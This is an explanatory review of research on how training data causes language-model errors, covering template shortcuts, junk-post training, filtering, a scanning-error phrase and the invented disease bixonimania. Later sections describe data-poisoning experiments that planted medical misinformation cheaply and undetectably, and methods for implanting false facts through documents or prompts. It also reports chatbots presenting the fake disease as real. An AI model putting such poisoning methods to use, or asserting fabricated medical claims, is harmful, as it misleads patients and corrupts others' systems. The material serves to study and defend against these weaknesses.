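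Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both groups with synonyms, and did better on unfamiliar templates when the researchers paraphrased them. Its scores fell with antonyms (from 0.67 to 0.22) and nonsense words (from 0.83 to 0.56). On the sentence-pair task, all four of its scores were nearly the same in both groups. The researchers suspect it had memorised the questions with their answers. It may also have worked out the task from the sentences and the list of possible answers, which remained when the instructions were nonsense.

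This method would probably find a gap even in a model with no link between grammar and subject. Suppose a model follows plain instructions well and convoluted ones badly. The plain templates will end up in the familiar group, because the model answers them correctly, and the convoluted ones in the other. Swapping in synonyms doesn't change how convoluted an instruction is, so the familiar group will score higher again.

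By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on grammar should do well on familiar templates even when the words are antonyms or nonsense. On tweets, OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks, scored just 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with nonsense, which looks more like reliance on particular words. GPT-4o fits the criteria better on sentence pairs, scoring 0.89 with both, but it scored only 0.44 with synonyms, and it is hard to see why a model would do worse with sensible instructions than with nonsense.

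The samples also seem to have been tiny. Llama's four scores on familiar tweet templates are all multiples of one sixth, and its four scores on unfamiliar ones are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were six prompts in one group and nine in the other. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

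### Related shortcuts in other models

*Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) examined school mathematics problems that five small open models had failed. A language model reworded each one to match the sentence structure of a similar problem that the failing model had solved. On one standard test, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and Qwen-7B's from 85% to 89%. But the researchers retried only the failures, so the scores could not fall, and some of the gain may come from second attempts or from rewrites that made the problems easier.

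Models can also make the opposite error and choose a plausible meaning over the one the grammar gives. In "the dog the cat chased", the cat does the chasing, although dogs more often chase cats. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that models relied more on plausibility as such sentences grew more complex, with accuracy gaps of over 25 percentage points between plausible and implausible sentences.

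Shaib co-wrote two 2026 studies of newer models, but neither repeats the template experiment. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of only 0.38 percentage points, while the score of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, fell by 5.66. Typing errors and odd spacing lowered scores more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the language more standard, so people's own rewordings could be harder. Newer models have overtaken both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

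*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a shortcut within single words. Drug names have standardised endings. For example, "-cillin" indicates a type of antibiotic. The researchers attached real endings to meaningless beginnings, producing names such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models about them, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models were generally more likely to treat these names as real drugs than they were to do so for names with meaningless endings, such as "dimiglimto". On multiple-choice questions that included "non-existent drug" as an option, larger models were more likely to choose the definition that matched the ending.

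To measure how far a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name, Mo and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the correct definition:

affix score = (*p*<sub>ending</sub> − *p*<sub>nonsense</sub>) / (*p*<sub>real</sub> − *p*<sub>nonsense</sub>)

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75, so three quarters of the name's contribution comes from its ending. The researchers averaged this score over ten invented variants of each name. They classified Qwen2.5-7B as depending mainly on the ending for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the full name for 157. It is reasonable to guess that dimicillin would be an antibiotic, much like guessing a birthplace from a surname. The danger is that a model will describe a nonexistent medicine as if it were on the market.

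Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and related evidence on them is mixed. When Mo and colleagues asked models about invented drugs without clinical context, OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model, was the most cautious. But when Romanou and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, typing errors and similar damage still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without written reasoning. In the experiments with cats and dogs, reasoning models were more accurate but still sometimes gave a plausible reading instead of the grammatical one.

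### Varying the wording of the training data

Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each subject area, so that no template is used only for geography or only for cuisine. They did not test this, and Zewe lists it among their plans for later work.

Two studies suggest that varied wording in training helps. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that without rewritten copies of the training text, a model could memorise facts and still score 0% on questions about them, and later instruction training did not fix this. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases of factual questions. The model then failed less often across different wordings of the same question, including on a second set of questions that was not used for training.

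Nvidia has also applied this remedy to a model in general use. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the accuracy of early Nemotron models varied by as much as 15 percentage points depending on how the instructions were phrased. The company generated instructions that differed in tone, sentence type, length and position, and trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture of 75% varied and 25% standard ones. The model's sensitivity to phrasing fell by about half on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The questions stayed the same, so the result supports varying the instructions around a question more than varying the grammar used in each subject.

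A direct test would compare a model trained on one template per relation with a model trained on many templates that the relations share. The original experiment's vague sentences would not work for this, because without a distinctive template, nothing would indicate whether "Catalonia has a fundamental association with" should end in "Spain" or "a province". The new sentences would have to state the relation explicitly.

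## Further training on junk social media posts

The experiments with surnames and sentence patterns used accurate but lopsided training text. Trivial text is another kind of poor data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four finished assistants on posts from Twitter, now X, and found that junk posts made them worse at reasoning. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people. The researchers published the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has accepted it, according to The Good Men Project's *AI Can Get ‘Brain Rot’ Like Humans Do*.

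The experiment did not test whether the models stated more falsehoods. Other researchers have studied how junk text affects a model's store of facts, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the model's size.

### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues started with a million public posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. A control post has more than 100 tokens and a combined count of 500 or less.

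Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted posts into "junk" and "high-quality". Its instructions described junk as clickbait, spam, posts too brief to have substance, and boasts about holidays and relationships. They also listed conspiracy theories and misinformation, so some of this junk was false as well as trivial. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched three human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

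The researchers could find only 1.22 million tokens of control posts that met the engagement definition, about as much text as ten novels, so they used that amount in every training set. They mixed junk and control posts in five proportions, from no junk to all junk, and trained each model on its set three times. Training on raw posts weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, so they then trained every model, and a copy of the original model, on the same 5,000 instruction examples.

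The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. All are small, and newer models have long outperformed them.

### Results for Llama 3 8B

One of the tests was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, which the models answered after an instruction to think step by step. Another came from RULER, a suite of tests on long texts, and required the model to pick out the most common words. Llama's scores, in per cent, were:

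| Training posts | Science (engagement) | Common words (engagement) | Science (quality) | Common words (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 96.8 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 97.3 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 68.2 |

Under the engagement definition, going from no junk to all junk lowered the science score from 72.1 to 57.2 and the common-words score from 83.7 to 52.3. (The paper's abstract has slightly higher starting points, 74.9 and 84.4. The figures here come from its detailed results, which the researchers also used for most of their follow-up comparisons.)

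Under the quality definition, the scores hardly changed when up to 80% of the posts were junk, but fell much further when all of them were. Even under the engagement definition, a mixture with 20% junk lowered the score on each test by less than one point. That is reassuring for ordinary pretraining, where social media is one source among many. The researchers put the share of social and user-generated text in the Pile, a public training collection, at about 17%, and not all of that is junk. They are mainly concerned about developers who update a finished model on a fresh batch of text, which could come largely from one platform.

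Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 88.0 to 83.5 on the science questions and Qwen3 4B from 90.3 to 86.4. On the common-words task, Qwen3 4B lost less than one point. The researchers later tried the much larger Llama 3 70B, which lost about 5 points on the science questions without written reasoning. They compared it only with the original model, so we can't tell how much of that loss further training on any text would have caused.

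### Skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that the models often left out reasoning, which they call thought-skipping. A model may answer with no reasoning at all, reason without a plan, or set out a plan and not complete it. The Llama model trained further on only junk posts got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and about 375 of those wrong answers contained no reasoning.

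The shortness of the posts explains part of the effect, probably because it teaches a model to write short responses, and their popularity seems to add to it. When the researchers trained Llama on posts chosen only for being short, it got 402 questions wrong, but only about 120 of those responses had no reasoning. In a separate comparison, choosing posts by popularity alone lowered the score on the science questions by 16.6 points, while choosing them by length alone lowered it by 10. It is not clear why popularity has this effect. The popular short posts contained more anger and negative sentiment than the control posts, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the damage.

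Factual errors made up 11.8% of the all-junk model's failures, compared with 33.3% for the model trained on short posts. A response without any reasoning contains no statements to check, so the lower share doesn't mean that the all-junk model knew more science.

When the models chose an answer without writing out their reasoning, junk lowered the score only from 46.2 to 41.6. This suggests that the training changed how Llama responded more than what it knew. The researchers also had the all-junk model revise its answers in response to criticisms. The results got worse when the model wrote the criticisms itself. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, thought-skipping fell to about the original level after six rounds, but some of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini pointing out mistakes in facts and logic.

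Further training repaired some of the damage. Up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped a little. Instruction training helped more when the researchers increased it from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions, compared with 20 before the repair, and 9 points below it on the whole RULER suite, compared with about 23. The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. It clearly outlasted these remedies, but both were small and general, and neither specifically trained the model to write out its reasoning again.

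### How much of the damage came from junk

Some of the loss would have happened with almost any text. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text, its science score fell from 77.2 to 66.6, about half of the 20-point fall that followed training on junk. Training on a random sample of tweets lowered the score to 66.8.

The results differ on RULER, where the original model scored 93.9 and training on ordinary web text lowered this only to 90.3. Training on random tweets lowered it to 76.4, and training on junk tweets lowered it to 71.0. So most of the damage to Llama's handling of long texts came from training on tweets of any kind, probably because tweets are short.

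Some results also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. With a rate ten times smaller, the RULER gap between models trained on junk posts and those trained on control posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, while the gap on science questions without written reasoning hardly changed.

The researchers also reported that junk made models more willing to follow harmful instructions. But under the quality definition, Llama's risk score rose from 61.4 to 84.4 after training on junk and to 83.8 after training on high-quality posts, so further training raised the risk by almost the same amount whatever the quality of the posts.

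There is fairly good evidence that training on short, popular posts harms a small model's reasoning more than training on the same amount of other text. But the evidence comes from one platform, and the largest effects come from one model.

### Junk that crowds out facts

Allen-Zhu and Li had already studied how junk data affects factual knowledge in 2024, in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-style models on invented biographies, much like those in the surname experiment, and measured how many bits of knowledge the models could store. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Specifying one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all of a person's details take about 47 bits.

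The models could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly 4 million people. With 100 appearances per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk to the training text. One eighth of the text described people whom the model should learn, and each of their facts still appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of its members never appeared. The models could not learn these people, yet their capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Longer training made up for most of this loss. When the useful facts appeared 1,000 times, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk.

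When the junk seven eighths of the training data described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, the models learned the useful facts as well as before. By this measure, a slogan repeated on a million pages does less harm than a million different product serial numbers.

The researchers reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography. With 300 appearances per fact, there was no loss compared with 100 appearances and no junk. The models were not told that the token indicated useful text, but they could learn this in training because the facts that followed it were repeated and the others were not.

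The junk in this experiment was a particularly hard case because it looked exactly like the useful text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages instead, mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value. These pages still kept models from learning facts, and the effect changed abruptly with the proportions of the mix. Models with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of 1.28 million biographies when these made up 30% or less of the training text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Longer training did not help much. At a share of 20%, a smaller model was trained on each biography in its set about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing.

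Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Suppose biographies make up a share *r* of the text, divided equally among *N* people. Memorising one person's details improves the model's predictions only when that person comes up, so the benefit is proportional to *r*/*N*. The model learns common patterns in web text instead, as long as using the same storage for them reduces the loss by more. Because the biographies are equally frequent, they all become worth storing at about the same value of *r*/*N*. A larger model has room left over after storing the most useful web patterns, so it starts to store biographies at a lower share.

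Removing half of the people while keeping the share *r* the same doubles *r*/*N*, so developers may be able to teach a model more facts by showing it fewer. When Gu and colleagues tried this, models memorised significantly more biographies. Rewriting the facts more compactly, so that each came up more often, also worked.

FineWeb-Edu is good text by most standards, so "junk" is a misleading name for the text that crowds out facts. A small model has limited capacity, and any text with more predictable patterns can use it up. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, a recent open model. Models like OLMo 2 still learn many of Wikipedia's facts, probably because they are larger and because other websites repeat them.

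### Labelling the source

Developers can test Allen-Zhu and Li's remedy on real text by putting each page's web address at the start of the page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less data to reach the same average score. It also tested scrambled addresses and concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source. This fits the earlier result, in which a token with no meaning of its own was enough.

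*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a similar saving, with training on 60 billion tokens matching the results of training on 100 billion. Labels giving a page's topic or quality score made no noticeable difference. This is a little surprising, since a quality score would seem to help a model separate good text from junk. A web address may be more useful because it is more specific. A model can use it to distinguish an encyclopedia from a shop even if both get the same score.

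Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, apparently because they had come to depend on a label that users don't normally supply. These three studies measured general performance or performance on artificial tasks, so they don't show how many more facts a model stores when its training text has labels.

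### Filtering, and what it removes

Developers usually delete junk from training data, and at ordinary scales this works. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens of web text. The models did significantly better on eight common tests when trained on filtered text than on a random sample. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad text in bulk rather than to select a tiny "golden" set, because small sets lack variety.

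A strict filter can remove rare facts along with the junk. Suppose a filter keeps 2.1% of pages, regardless of the facts they contain. A fact on 1,000 pages will almost certainly survive. A fact on ten pages has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.979¹⁰), and a fact on only one page has a 2.1% chance. Real filters favour informative pages, so they probably do better for encyclopedic facts, but they may do no better for facts that appear only on a badly written local page.

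Evidence from actual models is indirect. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a selection of English web pages that was five times larger than FineWeb-Edu and led to better results on knowledge tests. But the two selections differed in more than size, and the comparison doesn't show which facts the smaller one was missing.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) present the strongest challenge to filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version until more training stopped helping. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering.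 Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions.

Even deliberately damaged text did little harm to the larger models. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, and a model with 330 million parameters predicted normal text better than it did without them. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that the two are connected.

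This is consistent with the crowding-out experiments, where junk also hurt models that were too small for it. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest. But they evaluated their models mainly on text prediction, and a model can get better at predicting text while still missing rare facts.

Their result also doesn't justify abandoning filters now. For all of Common Crawl, they estimate that training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on text from one standard filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By their estimate, the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less.

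Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text, because they expect models to learn a falsehood that is repeated often enough, such as the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space. In a brief check of Common Crawl, they found far more pages that supported the right answers to exam questions than pages that contradicted them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. False text is more worrying on rare topics, where there may be no other page to contradict a false one.

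### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Some bad text may be worth keeping for a different reason. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The model that got 10% of its training text from 4chan was more toxic at first, scoring 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text.

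One way to make a model less toxic is steering, which shifts its internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score to 16.3, but the clean model's only to 36.3. Strong steering lowered the clean model's score to 19.8 but made it considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan model was less toxic and less damaged after weak steering than the clean model was after strong steering. Training on people's preferences also worked better on the 4chan model (27.5 against 38.9), while training on examples of good responses made only a small difference. The advantage shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

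Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without changing much else. Linear probes detected toxicity slightly better in a model trained on 4chan text. An earlier paper, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), weakly supports this view. Its filter removed about 9% of the Pile for toxicity, which lowered a model's ability to recognise toxic text by about 1% and its tendency to produce such text by about 18%. Filtering therefore seems worthwhile if developers don't plan to correct the model afterwards.

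False text may not work the same way. A model can learn to recognise toxicity from the text alone because it is usually visible in the words, but a false sentence often looks just like a true one.

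## A scanning error and an invented disease that models repeated

Language models repeated the names of a laboratory technique and an eye disease, neither of which exists. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably began as a scanning error, and models learned it from their training data. A researcher invented the disease, bixonimania, to test chatbots, and most of the evidence suggests that they found it through web search.

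### A phrase from a misread page

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had two columns, and the digitising process joined words across the gap. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces a 1959 page with "vegetative" in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

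The phrase reappeared in 2017 and 2019 in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The Iranian researchers probably meant scanning electron microscopy and may never have seen the old scans.

In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater and pointed it out on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published work. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found the phrase in several more papers, most with authors from Iran. Investigators treat such odd wording as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell places on the author list. The wastewater paper matched an advertisement for authorship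 on the messaging service Telegram, and Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. The publisher Elsevier at first defended one of them, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the authors had supposedly used the technique on cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

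### Which models had learned the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 (2020) did so consistently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced it too. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. GPT-3 could not search the web, so it must have learned the phrase in training. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests roughly when the phrase entered the training data.

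The researchers also compared what was publicly known about each model's training data, and concluded that the most likely source of the phrase was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT-3 was trained largely on Common Crawl, whereas GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT on Wikipedia and books. This is still an inference, because OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data and the researchers did not find the page that the phrase came from. GPT-3 also has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it could have memorised a phrase that appeared too rarely in GPT-2's training data for GPT-2 to learn.

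It is less clear how much the models helped spread the phrase in journals. A model that completes a passage from a garbled page has memorised something about that page, but it might not recommend the technique to someone who asks about microscopes. Magazinov's theory is that a model picked up the phrase and reproduced it in machine-written text, which other authors then plagiarised. The timing fits, because the phrase became more common in the 2020s. But plagiarists can also copy from human authors, and the papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3.

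Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and suggest that it may now be permanent. Deleting every page that contains it would be easy, but would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Because the phrase is now so well known and later models can learn from those explanations, it seems unlikely to be permanent, but similar errors that nobody has noticed are a harder problem.

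### An eye disease full of clues

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania after noticing how few of her students knew where language models get their data. It supposedly causes sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. Her team introduced it in a blog post in mid-March 2024, then posted two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) on 26 April and 6 May.

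The preprints were full of signs that they were fake. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser". The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The disease's name was another clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no real eye condition would carry, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*.

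Chatbots still described the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light and advised users to see an eye doctor. Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, reported that one person in 90,000 had it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match.

Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, which produces false answers more easily than describing symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

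Some scientists made the same mistake. A paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted it.

*Nature* reported on the experiment on 7 April 2026. Around that time, ChatGPT answered that the disease was probably made up or fringe, while Perplexity described it as emerging. When Straight Arrow News repeated the test in May for *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT did not mention bixonimania when given symptoms, and answered that it was not real when asked directly. The preprint server has taken down both papers.

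### Learned in training or found by search

An assistant can pick up a false statement from its training data or from a web page whose text a search tool adds to the prompt. Osmanovic Thunström expected the route to be training data from Common Crawl, though she also mentioned that chatbots now take in live information from the internet.

The dates suggest that at least the earliest answer came from a web search rather than training data. The Greek newspaper To Vima, in *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post. Developers need longer than that to train and release a model. Copilot could search the web with Bing, so it almost certainly found the blog. It also answered before either preprint existed, so its reply isn't evidence that it missed the jokes in them.

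Later answers could have come from training or from search, since a model trained in 2025 might have learned from the blog posts, the preprints and the paper that cited them. About a month after *Nature*'s report, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times writer that it did not recognise the disease's name, which it said might be a typo or internet slang. A model that had learned about the disease in training would probably have recognised the name, and one that had searched would probably have found the report. This single reply suggests that at least one model had learned little about the disease in training and had not looked it up.

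Asking each question with web search turned off would have been a cleaner test. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its source, because a model can present something from its prompt as if it already knew it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers placed false facts in the prompt and counted how often a model accepted them without citing the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so 77% of the time when the facts were plain sentences and about 40% of the time when they were in documents. The researchers were trying to get models to accept the facts, so ordinary search may produce lower rates.

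When a model repeats an error it found through search, the error can disappear within days, once someone removes the page or a better one ranks above it. An error learned in training stays in the model until the developer trains it further or replaces it, although search may hide the error in the meantime.

### Poisoned medical text

Neither incident shows how much false text it takes to change a model, because nobody controlled the amount. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University controlled it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They replaced a small part of the Pile, a public dataset for training language models, with medical misinformation written by a language model, and trained models on the result.

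Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. Generating the 2,000 false articles cost US$5, according to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The rest of the headline describes the whole model as "compromised", which exaggerates a modest increase, although the increase would matter in a system that gives many people medical advice.

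A model's answers about vaccines depend mainly on the vaccine text in its training data, so measuring the false articles as a share of the whole corpus understates the dose. If only 9 million other tokens in the corpus dealt with vaccines, the false articles would make up a tenth of the text on the subject.

A developer could not have detected the poisoning from ordinary medical benchmarks. The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones, probably because these tests cover all of medicine and include few questions on the poisoned topics.

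Alber and colleagues therefore built a separate check that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure does not count false alarms. A check like this should work well against an invented disease, which has no entry in the database, but it could also flag a real disease that is too new to have one.

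### Popular misconceptions

The best-known early test of learned falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a myth or misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model of the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at reproducing what people write.

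Those results describe models that had received little or no post-training. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model scored only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and post-training then improved its score considerably. The questions have also been public for five years, so a current model may have been trained on them and their answers. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model resists falsehoods in general.

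Post-training works well on popular myths because the people who write and rate the example answers know about those myths. Before *Nature*'s report, very few people outside Osmanovic Thunström's team could have written a correct answer about bixonimania.

### Why a majority of pages does not protect rare terms

The web pages that Mohri and colleagues checked mostly supported the right answers to exam questions, so a model that follows the majority will often be right. But this only helps against an isolated hoax if other pages cover the same subject.

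Training also seems to have little preference for truth beyond what the numbers provide. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false))

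The sum covers every wrong solution that the software generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would have a share of 50%. Comparing the correct solution with just one wrong solution would be misleading. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and ten wrong ones 0.05 each, the correct one is ten times as probable as any wrong one, but its share is still 50%.

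A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the correct solutions. The results were similar for models with up to 3 billion parameters, with shares of about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against consistent ones.

When consistent errors made up 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and that rose to 90% when they made up 80%. Krestnikov found one exception. When a consistent rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem, the largest of the original models still slightly favoured the correct solution (55.6%).

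These models were small and learned almost nothing but mathematics. In a further test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text again had no preference for the original.

Sources that repeat a false account of a rare term are likely to agree with each other and to outnumber those that correct it. Until *Nature* reported on the experiment, most of what had been written about bixonimania came from Osmanovic Thunström's team or from people who had relied on its preprints. These pages broadly agreed, and nobody else had much reason to write that the disease did not exist.

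*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models, using rarely covered facts that have two competing accounts, both verified. For each standard deviation of additional coverage of the less common account, models were about 15 percentage points more likely to recall both. More coverage of the common account mainly affected whether they recalled the fact at all. The researchers had to estimate coverage from a sample of web pages, because developers rarely disclose their training data. If the same holds for corrections, a single page debunking a hoax may not be enough for a model to recall the correction.

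### Whether credibility matters

Osmanovic Thunström gave her fictional author a university because she expected academic sources to carry more weight. In training, a university affiliation may matter less than she thought. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents to implant false facts. This worked better when the documents were consistent and stated the facts directly. Making the documents more realistic, for instance by removing unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", helped much less. Replacing fictional institutions with well-known ones also had little effect.

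Credibility matters more when the text is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from different kinds of sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. So if a chatbot found bixonimania by search, the fictional university and the team's decision to mention the disease in several places may both have made the chatbot more likely to accept it as real.

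### Corrections that don't reach the model

Taking down the preprints does not remove copies that developers have already collected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public training collection of scientific papers, contained about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Models seldom make up for this. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. When the models did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. A comparable test on 34,070 valid articles produced only 28 false claims of retraction, so a model's claim that an article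 had been retracted was informative, but such claims were too rare to offer much protection.

Gracia also studied errors in European Union laws that the EU had officially corrected. For example, the French version of one directive originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, when it should have been two. Gracia asked five models 59 questions whose answers depended on such corrections. Most of the 295 answers matched neither the original nor the corrected version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the uncorrected version. Only one answer was an admission of ignorance.

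When Gracia showed the models both versions without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and Mistral 7B, the smallest, did so 65% of the time.

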